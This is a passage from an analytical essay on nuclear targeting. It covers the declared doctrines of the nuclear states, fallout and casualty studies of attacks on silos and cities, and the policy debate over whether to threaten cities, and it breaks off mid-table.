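In November 2024 President Putin approved a new version of Russia's official policy on nuclear deterrence. It widened the conditions for nuclear use to include a conventional attack that critically threatens the country's sovereignty or territorial integrity. The policy gives almost no information about targets. In it, Russia promises "unacceptable damage" to an aggressor. One of its principles is to keep the enemy uncertain about the scale, time and place of a strike, so it is not meant to help anyone predict the targets.

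Soviet writers were more open about targets. *Military Strategy*, a 1962 textbook edited by Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, listed enemy nuclear forces, armies, industry and government as targets for the opening strikes and made no exception for cities. The Soviet promise never to use nuclear weapons first was less reliable. Leonid Brezhnev made it in 1982, and the Russian government dropped it in 1993.

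Present-day Russian officers have written a good deal about *graduated damage*, which means hurting an enemy in measured amounts so that it stops fighting. *Russian Strategy for Escalation Management* (2020), by Michael Kofman, Anya Fink and Jeffrey Edmonds, surveys these writings and describes a progression from demonstrations through single and grouped strikes to mass use. The early strikes might hit power stations, bridges, ports or arms factories, and the officers generally wanted to avoid heavy civilian casualties at that stage because these could provoke the escalation they hoped to prevent. Schelling gave the same advice, and it has the same weakness here, because the enemy has to notice the restraint. These writings are also a debate among specialists, and nobody outside the Russian general staff knows how much of it reached the plans.

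In 2024 the Financial Times described leaked Russian military documents from 2008 to 2014 that give a rare view of actual targets. Maps for training naval officers marked 32 NATO targets in Europe for Russia's fleets, including a shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness in northern England. The files also mention setting off a nuclear weapon in a remote place as a warning. Another document listed 160 sites in Japan and South Korea, of which 82 were military. The rest included bridges, tunnels, power stations and factories.

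Nearly half of that second list was therefore civilian infrastructure, though none of the targets was the population itself. The files are more than a decade old and come from training material, and part of the second list concerned conventional cruise missiles. The files fit the writings on graduated damage well, but they don't cover what Russia would do after losing a city.

Some Russian weapons seem intended for more than military targets. In November 2015 Russian television showed, supposedly by accident, a page describing a nuclear-powered torpedo now called Poseidon. Its stated task was to destroy important economic sites on an enemy's coast and contaminate wide areas with radiation, leaving them unusable for a long time. The torpedo would take many hours or days to cross an ocean, which is too slow to disarm an enemy but suits retaliation, or a threat of retaliation that no missile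 defence could stop. Putin described it more mildly in 2018, naming aircraft carriers, coastal fortifications and infrastructure as targets. In October 2025 he announced a successful test of its reactor.

Russia's Poseidon is the clearest example of a current weapon advertised for countervalue use, though Russia may have leaked it on state television mainly to frighten American planners. Russia also has many accurate missiles, and the Defense Intelligence Agency estimates that it has up to 2,000 warheads for regional use, most of which would be better suited to attacking bases and armies than New York.

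### China

China has said since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never use nuclear weapons first, and it repeated the pledge in a white paper on arms control in November 2025. Its stated strategy is to counterattack in self-defence. If Chinese leaders keep to this policy, they will choose targets only after nuclear weapons have exploded on China. By then many of the enemy's silos might be empty, which in the exchange model can favour strikes on cities.

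For decades China had about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States. They carried multi-megaton warheads but were inaccurate, so large cities were almost the only targets they could reliably destroy. Outside analysts therefore usually classed China as a minimum-deterrence state that would retaliate against cities. But a 2004 Chinese textbook for missile officers, which foreign scholars have studied, discussed striking political and economic centres, military bases, command posts and transport hubs, partly for the psychological shock.

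China's new silos have reopened the question, but they don't show where the missiles are aimed, since the same missile can hit Chicago or an American missile field. The size of China's stockpile is slightly better evidence. To aim two warheads at each of the 400 American missiles in silos, China would need 800 warheads, more than its whole stockpile of about 620. The US government expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. A strike on every American silo would then be possible in theory, but it would leave China few warheads for anything else, and American submarines at sea could still retaliate.

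Specialists disagree about why China is expanding its arsenal. Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan argued in a 2023 article in *International Security* that China mainly fears that better American sensors, missile defences and conventional weapons threaten its ability to retaliate. If so, its targets need not have changed. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment puts more weight on politics, and thinks Chinese leaders believe a larger arsenal will make the United States treat their country with more respect but have not worked out in detail how they would use it. American officials suspect that China wants to deter the United States from intervening if China launches a conventional attack on Taiwan.

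The last of these would make regional military targets more important, and China has been building weapons suited to striking them. Its DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead and is accurate enough to threaten the American base on Guam. In August 2026 Chinese state television showed a bomber carrying a nuclear-capable ballistic missile, the Jing Lei-1, during an anti-ship exercise. The missile may have had only a conventional role in the exercise, since an aircraft carrier is also a very attractive target for conventional weapons.

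Misreading such signs is dangerous. In *The Risks of Getting Russian and Chinese Nuclear Strategy Wrong*, Cunningham and Ven Bruusgaard (2026) warn that governments may misjudge whether and how their rivals would use nuclear weapons first, because the great powers approach first use differently. Creedon and colleagues worry similarly that analysts assume Russian and Chinese leaders think like Americans. The same worry applies to targets. An American planner who sees a rival's accurate missiles and silos may infer a plan for a disarming strike, because that is what the United States would want them for.

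### Britain and France

For much of the Cold War, British planners tried to ensure that they could destroy Moscow without American help, a requirement known as the "Moscow criterion". When the Soviet Union built missile defences around the city, Britain spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, an upgrade that used decoys to get its Polaris warheads through.

A secret 1978 study led by the official Antony Duff considered several options for a British strike. Britain could destroy the Soviet command centres in and around Moscow, or damage Moscow, Leningrad and two other large cities so badly that they stopped functioning. If it could not get through Moscow's defences, it could do the same to Leningrad and about nine other cities instead. Another option was to do grave damage to 30 targets outside Moscow. The government said nothing in public about targeting cities.

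In 1980 the government still declined to reveal its plans, but it said that its idea of deterrence was to threaten "key aspects of Soviet state power". Officials could sincerely prefer this wording to a threat against civilians, but it would have made little difference to Muscovites living near the Kremlin.

Britain is deliberately vague about when, how and on what scale it would use nuclear weapons. Its force may have only one submarine at sea and could not disarm Russia, so outside analysts generally assume that Britain still threatens the Russian state and its capital. In June 2025 the government announced that it would buy 12 F-35A aircraft and join NATO's mission to deliver American nuclear bombs. The bombs would be better suited to attacking airfields or troops, but Britain would need American consent to use them.

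French leaders were much blunter. In the 1960s, France's *anti-cités* strategy explicitly threatened Soviet cities. Officials justified it as the only way for a weak state to deter a strong one. By one account, President de Gaulle said that France would soon be able to kill 80 million Russians and that nobody would lightly attack a country that could do that. This is the same reasoning that applies to small arsenals in the exchange model.

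France described its targets differently after the Cold War. In 2001 President Chirac said that a French strike would first hit an aggressor's political, economic and military "centres of power". In 2006 he added that France did not have to choose between doing nothing and annihilating a regional enemy, and that it had reduced the number of warheads on some submarine missiles to allow a more limited strike. President Macron used much the same wording in 2020 and kept the old French idea of a single nuclear warning shot before a larger attack.

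France's targets have probably changed less than its language. An economic centre of power is hard to separate from a city, and France's own would all be in or around Paris. France can now strike more precisely, so the new wording could describe a real change in targeting. But a government that had become embarrassed by the old threat could also have adopted this wording while keeping most of the old aiming points.

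In March 2026 Macron announced a larger arsenal and a policy of "forward deterrence", which involves neighbouring allies more closely in French nuclear planning. Acton and Panda classify the policy as an effort to reassure those allies. It changes which countries France might use nuclear weapons to protect. The extra warheads could cover more targets, but they are too few to threaten a disarming strike on Russia's forces.

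### India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel

The newer nuclear states face enemies close by, and two of them talk about targets more freely than the older ones.

| State | Official words | Weapons | What outsiders infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | No first use; retaliation will be "massive" and cause "unacceptable damage" (2003) | Increasingly accurate missiles, some with several warheads | Cities in the past; perhaps a growing interest in Pakistan's nuclear forces |
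| Pakistan | No published doctrine; a senior adviser lists "counter-value, counter-force and battlefield targets" (2023) | From the 60-kilometre Nasr to missiles that can reach all of India | Invading troops first, cities as the last resort |
| North Korea | A 2022 law on automatic retaliation against hostile forces and their command | Short-range missiles, and others that can reach the United States | Limited strikes in Korea to end a war quickly; American cities as hostages |

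India's official nuclear doctrine promises massive retaliation without naming cities as targets, though the phrase suggests them. Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang argued in *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019) that some Indian officials had become interested in destroying Pakistan's weapons before they could be fired. They cited remarks by retired officials and India's purchase of accurate missiles, surveillance systems and missile defences beyond what it would need to retaliate against cities. This partly conflicts with Acton and Panda's statement that only two states have pursued counterforce, although interest in the capability does not mean India has it. India's defence minister also said in 2019 that the country's no-first-use policy might depend on circumstances.

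The adviser in the table is Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who ran Pakistan's nuclear planning for many years. By naming every category of target, he can make Indian generals worry about all of them. The short-range Nasr missile suggests that Pakistan really intends to threaten advancing tanks, possibly on its own soil, since the launcher would have to be close to the fighting.

North Korea is the most specific about its targets. In 2013 its state media published a photograph of Kim Jong-un beside a map labelled as a plan to strike the US mainland, with lines running to American cities. In 2023 it described drills for nuclear strikes on South Korean command centres and airfields. The Atlantic Council's *A five pillar plan to deter strategic attacks* (2025) quotes the Defense Intelligence Agency's view that North Korea is moving from deterrence alone towards limited nuclear use on the peninsula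 to control escalation and end a war early. Both sets of targets can fit one strategy, in which Kim strikes bases in the South and threatens American cities such as San Diego to deter the United States from retaliating. But South Korea's defence ministry is in Seoul, so even a strike that fully complies with the 2022 law could hit a city of more than nine million people.

Israel has published no nuclear doctrine and made no official statement about targets. Foreign writers have long speculated that it would destroy its enemies' cities if it faced defeat, a strategy they call the "Samson option".

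## How many civilians would die, and how likely is deliberate city targeting?

Analysts have modelled how many civilians would die in several kinds of nuclear attack, including some aimed only at military targets. They have much less evidence for estimating how likely a government is to attack a city on purpose.

### Fallout from attacks on silos

Missile silos are built to survive anything but a very close explosion, so an attacker has to detonate a warhead at or near ground level to destroy one. The fireball sucks up soil, which mixes with the bomb's radioactive remains. About ten minutes later the mixture has formed a cloud several miles high, according to Scientific American's *Who Would Take the Brunt of an Attack*, and the wind carries it away as particles settle out of it as fallout. A warhead meant to flatten a city would usually explode high in the air, which spreads the blast more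 widely and produces much less local fallout. Attacks on silos are therefore especially dangerous to people who live far from the target.

China's three new silo fields are in thinly populated areas near Yumen, Hami and Ordos. In *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks*, Philippe and Stepanov (2023) modelled an American attack on the 270 silos that outside analysts had identified there by January 2022, with two 300-kiloton warheads exploding on the ground at each silo. They simulated the attack for every day of 2021, using weather records to track the fallout for 48 hours. They then estimated how much radiation people would absorb over two weeks and how many would die.

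About 80 percent of the radioactivity starts out between 8 and 15 kilometres up, where fast winds usually blow eastward. Those winds can reach 50 metres a second, which would carry air the 700 kilometres from Ordos to Beijing in about four hours.

| Deaths in China from fallout | People shelter indoors | People do not shelter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average over the year | 4.6 million | 17.9 million |
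| Worst day | 13.9 million | 46.6 million |

Strikes on the Ordos field cause about 70 percent of the deaths. Philippe and Stepanov warn that about half of Beijing's 21 million people could die even if they had time to take shelter. This must describe a very bad day for fallout, since 10 million deaths in Beijing would be more than twice the average for the whole country. Fallout also kills about 15,000 people in North Korea, South Korea, Japan and Mongolia on an average day if they shelter, and more than 400,000 in North Korea alone on the worst day.

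Shelter makes such a difference because fallout loses its strength quickly. The model uses a standard rule for the dose rate *R* at *t* hours after the explosion, where *R*₁ is the rate at one hour:

$$R(t) = R_1\,t^{-1.2}$$

After seven hours the rate is about a tenth of *R*₁, and after two days about a hundredth. If fallout lands 12 hours after the explosion, people in the open receive more than half of their two-week dose in the next two days. But the dose outdoors in Beijing could exceed 20 grays (the gray is a unit of absorbed radiation), and about 4 grays kills half the people exposed to it. At 20 grays, a building would have to keep out four-fifths of the radiation to give its occupants an even chance of surviving.

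These figures could be too high or too low. Newer fuses let a warhead destroy a silo from slightly above the ground, which would cut the fallout by about half on average. Planners might still explode the second warhead on the surface, because the first could have reshaped the ground around the silo. The share of the explosion's energy that comes from splitting atoms is also uncertain, and it affects how much radioactive material is produced. Philippe and Stepanov left out contaminated food and water, later cancers and China's older nuclear bases, all of which would add deaths. An average in the millions seems reasonable to expect, but the estimates are too uncertain for the second digit to mean much.

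Philippe and other colleagues published a similar calculation for the United States in *Scientific American*. In their model, an 800-kiloton warhead explodes at each of 450 American silos. Depending only on the weather, the deaths range from 340,000 for an attack on 1 July 2021 to 4.6 million for one on 2 December, with an average of 1.4 million.

This attack uses 360 megatons, more than twice the 162 megatons in the Chinese case, yet on average it kills less than a third as many people as the Chinese attack does when people shelter. The comparison is rough because the American calculation covers four days of radiation and the Chinese one covers two weeks. The American toll is probably lower mainly because far fewer people live downwind of Montana and North Dakota than downwind of Ordos.

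In 1978 General Lew Allen, the Air Force chief of staff, described the American silos as "a great sponge" that would absorb Soviet warheads. An enemy that had to attack hundreds of silos would have fewer weapons left for other targets, including cities. By this argument, the silos protect people in New York but put people in the Midwest at greater risk.

### Targets in and around cities

Moscow would be in danger even if American planners targeted nothing in the city. An air base for nuclear bombers and a base for mobile missiles lie within 200 kilometres of it, a silo field within 250, and a second mobile missile base within 350. Acton points out that these sites more or less surround the city, so fallout from strikes on them would probably reach Muscovites whichever way the wind blew.

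American target lists probably include Moscow. The city has military and security headquarters in its centre, and there appear to be several deep shelters for Russian leaders in and around it. There also appears to be at least one shelter for Chinese leaders on the edge of Beijing. To destroy a deeply buried shelter, the United States would probably have to use one of its most powerful warheads, and perhaps more than one.

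Industry and internal security are spread much more widely than the few command posts and shelters. Some refineries and arms factories are isolated, but Acton argues that destroying only those would not end Russia's or China's capacity to sustain a war. An attacker that wanted to break the government's hold on the country would also have to attack regional centres outside the capital, such as St Petersburg, which has 6 million people. China has about 19 cities with more than 5 million people.

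Acton thinks that if the United States attacked everything that Payne's group and like-minded officials want it to threaten, it could kill tens of millions of Russians and more than 100 million Chinese. These are informed guesses, and he says that actual policy may be more restrained. His criticism of how people use casualty studies is better supported. Payne's group wrote that decades of rigorous research had found that counterforce attacks that avoid cities would cause much lower civilian losses than attacks on cities. Acton agrees, but the counterforce attacks in those studies spare urban targets that the same officials say the United States must be able to destroy. A fair comparison would either include those targets in the counterforce attack or also leave the most populous ones out of the alternative.

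### What older studies found

The best-known estimates of deaths from a full attack on nuclear forces are based on arsenals that no longer exist. In 1986 William Daugherty, Barbara Levi and Frank von Hippel modelled a Soviet attack with 2,839 warheads on 1,215 targets in the United States. The targets included silos, bomber and submarine bases, weapons stores, radars and national command posts, and some were in or near cities such as San Francisco and Chicago. They estimated that the attack would kill between 13 and 34 million people. Russia now has roughly 1,800 deployed warheads, too few to carry out that attack.

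In 2001 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, modelled a US attack on Russian nuclear forces, based on what outsiders knew of an option in the SIOP for such a strike. In the model, the United States fired 1,289 warheads at silos, missile garrisons, submarine and bomber bases, weapons plants and command links. Depending on the month, the simulated attack killed 8 to 12 million people and left 11 to 17 million dead or injured in total.

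| Study | Attack | Warheads | Deaths | Arsenal |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Daugherty, Levi and von Hippel (1986) | Soviet Union on US nuclear forces | 2,839 | 13–34 million | Past |
| NRDC (2001) | United States on Russian nuclear forces | 1,289 | 8–12 million | Past |
| Philippe and Stepanov | United States on 270 Chinese silos | 540 | 4.6 million on average, with shelter | Recent |
| *Scientific American* | Attack on 450 US silos | 450 | 1.4 million on average | Recent |

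The two recent studies cover only silos, whereas the two older ones include ports, airfields and command posts, some of them near large populations. The falling numbers therefore don't establish a trend. None of the four studies includes a general attack on industry or political leaders.

The NRDC also modelled a small attack on Russian cities. It found that the United States could kill or injure more than 50 million Russians with 150 warheads from silos or 192 from submarines. That is at least three times as many casualties as in its modelled attack on Russian nuclear forces, with less than a sixth as many warheads. Counterforce can therefore harm far fewer civilians than attacking cities, provided that the attacker strikes only nuclear forces.

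An earlier study of China by the same group and the Federation of American Scientists also found a large difference. At the time, China had only about 20 silo-based missiles that could reach the United States. The study, *New Report*, gives up to 40 million casualties from a Chinese attack on American cities with 20 missiles, and up to 11 million from an American attack on the 20 Chinese silos. China could now fire many more than 20 missiles, and an attacker would have many more silos to destroy.

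Official studies from the Cold War are also limited by their assumption that each side would strike only once. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, published in 1979 by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found this assumption in all the analyses it examined and says a longer war was more likely. A longer war would make fallout harder to survive, because a family might be able to shelter in a basement for four days but not through two months of repeated attacks.

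In April 2026 the NRDC and the Federation of American Scientists announced the *Nuclear Targeting Project* (2026), which will succeed the 2001 study and cover both Russia and China. It may produce better figures. The two groups had no results to publish at that point, and they will have to guess at the secret plans they are modelling.

### Smoke and famine

All these figures leave out deaths from hunger. Burning cities could send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and damage harvests for years, even in countries far from the war. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. Their worst case for a war between India and Pakistan that used less than 3 percent of the world's nuclear weapons was about 2.5 billion deaths (Responsible Statecraft's *How even a limited nuclear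 war would destroy the planet* (2022) reports both figures).

The US National Academies reviewed the science in 2025 and found large gaps, from how much would burn to how societies would cope with lost harvests. *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) argues that governments should be required to consider such effects in their nuclear strategies. A Rutgers University summary of the article acknowledges that nobody is sure how fires would spread through a modern city or how much of the smoke would reach the upper atmosphere.

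A burning city would contribute to famine whatever the attacker's reason for striking it. A strike on a ministry would burn many of the same buildings as a strike on the surrounding flats. Warheads exploding over desert silos would burn much less, so an attack that avoided cities might spare far more people abroad than in the country attacked. But that benefit would also shrink with each urban headquarters on the target list.

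### Rodriguez, Brennan and the chance of a deliberate attack

In 2019 Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated how many people nuclear explosions would kill directly in a war between Russia and NATO. She expected both sides to attack nuclear forces, which would kill about 20 million people. She thought each side would probably not go on to attack cities deliberately, for strategic reasons much like Schelling's. She put the chance that the United States would do so at about 25 percent, and the chance that Russia would at about 40 percent. Her 90 percent ranges were very wide, from 5 to 59 percent for the United States and from 7 to 81 percent for Russia.

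These probabilities have a large effect on the answer. Let *F* be the deaths from attacks on nuclear forces, *p*_R and *p*_U the chances that Russia and the United States attack cities, and *D*_U and *D*_R the deaths that such attacks would cause in the United States and Russia. Expected deaths are then

$$E = F + p_R D_U + p_U D_R$$

Rodriguez put *D*_U at 48 million and *D*_R at 56 million. With *F* at 20 million, the formula gives about 53 million. Her own simulation, which drew values from all of each range, gave 51 million, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 75 million. If both probabilities were zero, the total would be 20 million, and if both were 100 percent, it would be 124 million. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from these two probabilities, for which she had almost no data.

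Rodriguez's figure for deaths from deliberate city attacks is also probably too high, because she based the deaths from a Russian attack on the average number of warheads she expected, about 230. In her model, the first 10 warheads on American cities kill almost 9 million people, while the 241st to 250th kill only 11,000 between them. Suppose half of such attacks used 10 warheads and half used 450. The average would still be 230, but the average death toll would be about 23 million, not the 37 million her method gives before she adds second hits on the largest cities.

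By the same estimates, a counterforce attack could kill far more people if it included even a few targets in cities. Rodriguez expected a Russian attack on American nuclear forces, with about 1,100 warheads, to kill 8.7 million people. Ten more warheads, aimed at one headquarters in each of the ten largest cities, could roughly double the death toll.

Rodriguez wrote that the United States and Russia seemed to have moved away from countervalue targeting as their weapons improved. Topher Brennan objected that she had misread American doctrine. He pointed out that the target categories in American plans had barely changed between 1976 and 2009 and still included national leaders and war-supporting infrastructure. He thought an attack on Moscow was almost certainly among the president's options. He accepted that a 400-kiloton warhead over the Kremlin would kill fewer people than the 9-megaton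 bombs of the 1950s, but it would still be far more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb.

Brennan also distrusted the official terms. American leaders had called Hiroshima a military target too. Under George W. Bush, officials working on a doctrine document proposed replacing "countervalue targeting" with "critical infrastructure targeting", but in the end they used neither term. Brennan saw no sign that the targets had changed. A government could therefore sincerely promise not to target civilians and still plan to explode a nuclear weapon in the middle of a capital.

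He also corrected Rodriguez on Russia. She had cited a list of American military sites as evidence of what Russia would attack, but the list concerned weapons that Russia was only threatening to build. She had overlooked the Poseidon torpedo, whose stated task is to contaminate an enemy's coast.

Rodriguez accepted both corrections and said she would reconsider the Russian figure. She also agreed that attacks on military targets would hit cities. Her estimate of direct deaths already allowed for some of this, because it drew on studies with targets near San Francisco and Chicago, but her separate work on famine did not allow enough for it. She did not change her view on the United States, citing the Pentagon's 2013 promise not to target civilians intentionally, which was more recent than Brennan's evidence.

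### What counts as attacking a city

Rodriguez and Brennan disagreed less than it first appeared. Rodriguez thought Brennan was saying that both countries would definitely attack cities as targets in their own right. Brennan had said only that the countries' plans included options to do so, and he gave no probability that a leader would choose one. Rodriguez was estimating the chance of something narrower than he had in mind, an attack on cities with the "sole and explicit aim" of killing civilians and disabling industry.

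| Strike | Deliberate city attack, as Rodriguez defined it? | Would it kill many people in a city? |
|---|---|---|
| Silo in a remote desert | No | Only through fallout |
| Security headquarters in central Moscow | No | Yes |
| Urban steelworks, to cripple industry | Yes | Yes |
| Residential district, to kill its people | Yes | Yes |

A resident of central Moscow would care about the last column, and could accept Rodriguez's figure in full while still expecting the city to be destroyed. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 25 percent chance of a deliberate attack on Russian cities and, if that doesn't happen, a 50 percent chance of a strike on a headquarters in Moscow. The chance that Moscow is hit is then up to 62.5 percent.

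The steelworks is a problem for Rodriguez's argument about the United States because her definition includes attacks meant to disable industry, which the 2013 promise does not rule out. For an all-out war, 25 percent looks low if those attacks count, but it may be too high if only attacks meant to kill as many civilians as possible do.

Rodriguez also considered a more pessimistic case, in which both countries would attack only cities and would be more likely to do so on a large scale. Expected deaths rose from 51 million to 88 million. The higher figure is hard to interpret because this version leaves out attacks on nuclear forces. It is also lower than the 104 million deaths she gives elsewhere for a war in which both countries certainly attack cities. Still, changing the assumptions about targets, within the range that informed people hold, can add tens of millions of expected deaths.

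### Other forecasts

Very few people have published forecasts about city targeting by a particular country. One exception is *What fraction of nuclear weapon detonations by the US by 2050* (2021), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about the share of American detonations that will be on cities with more than 1,500 people per square kilometre. The combined forecast has a median of about 2.7 percent, and its middle half runs from about 0.75 to 9.3 percent, but only eight people had contributed to it.

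The Metaculus figure is much lower than Rodriguez's 25 percent, but the two are compatible because they measure different things. Rodriguez estimates the chance that the United States deliberately attacks any Russian city, whereas Metaculus forecasts the share of all American detonations that would hit cities for any reason, including a strike on a headquarters in central Moscow. If the United States fired 300 warheads in a war, 2.7 percent would be about eight, enough to devastate several large cities. With so few forecasters, the Metaculus figure adds little to Rodriguez's estimate.

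### Why nobody can check these numbers

Forecasters normally judge their accuracy by comparing many predictions with what happened. A weather forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain on each of a hundred days can check whether it rained on about thirty of them. Only one war has involved nuclear attacks, and the country attacked had no nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) concludes that forecasters lack the data they would need to calibrate their predictions.

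A single nuclear war would also provide little evidence about which estimate of city targeting was right. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a deliberate attack on cities in a nuclear war at 25 percent, another puts it at 60 percent, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be right. If a war included such an attack, the observer should raise the chance that the second analyst is right only from 50 to about 71 percent. People might still disagree about whether a strike on a capital counted as deliberate city targeting.

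Experts differ much more widely than those two analysts. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment held three workshops on crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China. Thirty-six forecasters and specialists estimated the chance that each crisis would escalate from one stage to the next, from the first deaths to nuclear strikes on an American state. For one Chinese scenario, their estimates of the chance of the final outcome differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, the expected wait for an all-out nuclear war would be about 11 seconds on one participant's figures and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe on another's.

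Much of this spread comes from multiplying probabilities. A 10 percent chance of escalation at each of five steps gives 1 in 100,000 for the whole sequence, while a 1 percent chance at each step gives 1 in 10 billion. The Carnegie researchers found no relationship between participants' backgrounds and their estimates, so expertise did not help to choose between them. In about two-thirds of cases, participants thought a nuclear war was more likely to stop at an early stage than to become all-out. That is mildly encouraging for cities, although the researchers did not ask about targets.

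Rodriguez's percentages avoid part of this problem because they assume a war is already under way. But that makes them harder to test, because a conditional forecast can't be checked if its condition never arises. In the autumn of 2022, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies saw a 50 percent chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded his troops at Kherson. The Biden administration responded with a diplomatic campaign against nuclear use. Russia withdrew its troops in November before Ukraine could surround them, so we can't know whether 50 percent was a good estimate.

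## Should states threaten cities?

Governments have to decide what to threaten even though nobody can check a forecast about city targeting. In their 2023 Atlantic Council paper, Lieber and Press argued for threatening cities. Former Pentagon officials replied that the threat would be weak, immoral and illegal. Other strategists would rather threaten factories and refineries than cities or missiles.

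### A hundred weapons for the worst case

Lieber and Press propose what they call a hybrid strategy. If a state such as North Korea, with a small, vulnerable arsenal, used a nuclear weapon, the United States would try to destroy the rest of that arsenal, as it plans to now. But it would warn Russia and China that it would answer a massive attack on American cities by striking their cities with a hundred or so weapons. Lieber and Press reject minimum deterrence because a president who could only destroy cities would have no good response to a single weapon used on a battlefield.

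Their argument starts from three rules that American planners follow. The force has to survive an attack without being on high alert, it can't depend on one kind of launcher, and it aims only at military targets. They think the last rule enlarges the arsenal the most. An enemy can add hundreds of military targets in a few years by digging silos, while the number of its large cities hardly changes.

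China's growing nuclear arsenal adds what they call the "third man in" problem. If Russia attacked and the United States used its surviving weapons to retaliate, China could then threaten the United States when it had few weapons left. Fear of this might stop Washington from retaliating against Russia at all, which might make Russia bolder.

A simple calculation shows how the problem grows. Suppose that a share *s* of American weapons survives each attack, and that the United States needs *R* weapons to retaliate against Russia and later *C* weapons to retaliate against China. It must start with at least

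$$N = \frac{R}{s} + \frac{C}{s^2}$$

The last term is divided by *s*² because the weapons kept for China must survive two attacks. If half survive each attack and each reply takes 500 weapons, the United States needs 3,000 to reply to both countries, compared with 1,000 for Russia alone. If each reply takes only 100 weapons, aimed at cities, it needs 600 for both.

The saving is large, but it depends on *s*. In Lieber and Press's rough example, it takes 1,000 weapons to guarantee that 100 survive, so *s* is 0.1. At that rate, the United States would need 11,000 weapons to be sure of punishing both enemies in turn, even if it aimed only at cities. To need fewer, it would have to make the hundred weapons for China nearly invulnerable to a second attack. In practice that means putting them on submarines at sea, but Lieber and Press are wary of relying on submarines alone.

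Finally, Lieber and Press argue that the rule against aiming at cities saves few lives because of co-location and fallout. They call present policy a "costly fiction". But if strikes on urban headquarters already punish the enemy, the United States could plan to destroy the same number of headquarters however many silos China builds, without needing a bigger arsenal. Lieber and Press consider this objection and dismiss the policy it defends as "sleight-of-hand". They expect opponents of nuclear weapons to attack the policy as disproportionate, and advocates of a larger arsenal to treat each new silo as a reason for more warheads. This forecast about American politics does not show that a larger arsenal is necessary.

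The hybrid strategy might also do less to slow an arms race than its proponents hope. The United States would still keep and improve the weapons that can destroy silos, so Russia and China would have much the same reasons to worry about their own forces. Lieber and Press say the United States needs no more of these weapons unless it wants to limit damage from both countries at once, but some American strategists may want that. Amato (2025), in *A “One-War” Warfighting Construct No Longer Applies to U.S. Nuclear Strategy*, argues that planning for one war is not enough when America faces two nuclear rivals of its own size. A Heritage Foundation paper by Peters and Glickman (2026), *The Nuclear Force of Necessity*, proposes a force for what it calls a near-term deterrence crisis. By contrast, the Pentagon's 2026 review, which Liang describes, seems to be moving towards regional options and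 away from disarming strikes.

### The former officials' reply

Payne, Harvey and colleagues answered Lieber and Press a few months later in *The Rejection of Intentional Population Targeting for “Tripolar” Deterrence* (2023). Their first objection is that a threat to cities does not target what enemy leaders value most. The Scowcroft Commission, which advised President Reagan on missiles in 1983, said planners should ask what would deter Soviet leaders rather than Americans. Payne's group thinks rulers in Moscow and Beijing see their people as expendable. They note that Mao Zedong reportedly said the deaths of hundreds of millions of Chinese people would be "no great loss".

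Mao's remark is poor evidence, because the leader of a much weaker country had good reason to sound unafraid of American bombs. The objection also matters less for larger attacks. A hundred weapons on Russian cities would destroy many of the ministries and police headquarters that keep the government in power. Acton points out that leaders who survived a large enough attack would have no functioning state to rule. What rulers value matters more when the threatened attack is small, because a planner can then choose between a barracks and a power station.

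The second objection is that the enemy would not believe the threat. American officials concluded long ago that Moscow was unlikely to expect the United States to destroy Russian cities to defend an ally, since Russia could destroy American cities in return. This is a good argument against threats made on behalf of allies, but it is weaker against a threat reserved for an enemy that has already destroyed American cities, because the president would have less left to protect and the public might demand revenge. Lieber and Press mostly limit their threat to that case, but in one passage they extend it to attacks on allied cities, where the objection is much stronger.

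Payne and colleagues also doubt that a smaller American arsenal would slow an arms race. They cite historical studies finding that American programmes did not generally drive the Soviet build-up. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, said that the Soviets built whether or not the United States did. Evidence about China suggests otherwise. Kristensen and colleagues quote Robert Walpole, a CIA official, who told the Senate in 2002 that China began developing mobile long-range missiles because the new American Trident missile could hit its silos. China may react to American accuracy even if the Soviet Union mostly followed its own plans. Since the hybrid strategy would keep the accurate missiles, this evidence supports a more radical change than Lieber and Press propose.

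Payne's group says that aiming at military targets has not made deterrence less stable in decades of crises, and that anyone who claims otherwise should have to prove it. But we would expect no nuclear war if either policy worked, or if neither side had wanted one. The group also expects a city strategy to cost more overall, because the United States would need larger conventional forces to make up for a less believable nuclear threat. It gives no figures, and the argument works only if the threat would be less believable.

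They also object on moral grounds, partly because deliberate attacks on cities would kill many more civilians. Acton pointed out that this difference shrinks if the United States also strikes the urban targets they want it to threaten.

### Factories and refineries

Acton would have the United States stop targeting nuclear forces, their command systems and political leaders. It would still target conventional military forces and the industry that supports a war, both of which are probably already in American plans. The smallest option might be one low-yield weapon used against an isolated base. The largest would destroy Russia or China as a functioning state and include targets in cities.

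Acton mainly wants to make an enemy less afraid of losing its nuclear weapons, because in a conventional war that fear could push Russia or China into using them first. But foreign governments cannot inspect the American target list, and a missile that can destroy an arms factory can often also destroy a silo. A new targeting policy would therefore reassure them only if the United States also changed its forces in ways they could see.

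He accepts that his plan might kill more civilians in an all-out war but thinks it would make such a war less likely. If a war under his plan killed 20 percent more people, the plan would have to cut the chance of war by more than a sixth to reduce expected deaths. A president could also tell planners to choose targets so that the death toll would not rise.

In their proposal for minimum deterrence, Kristensen and colleagues would visibly change American thermonuclear warheads by disabling the second stage, which produces most of the explosion. This would leave yields of about ten kilotons at most. To estimate the effects of a strike on infrastructure, they chose twelve Russian sites: three oil refineries, three steelworks, two aluminium plants, a nickel plant and three power stations. They used a Pentagon computer model to simulate one weapon exploding above each site, high enough to avoid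 local fallout.

| Yield of each weapon | Killed | Killed or injured |
|---:|---:|---:|
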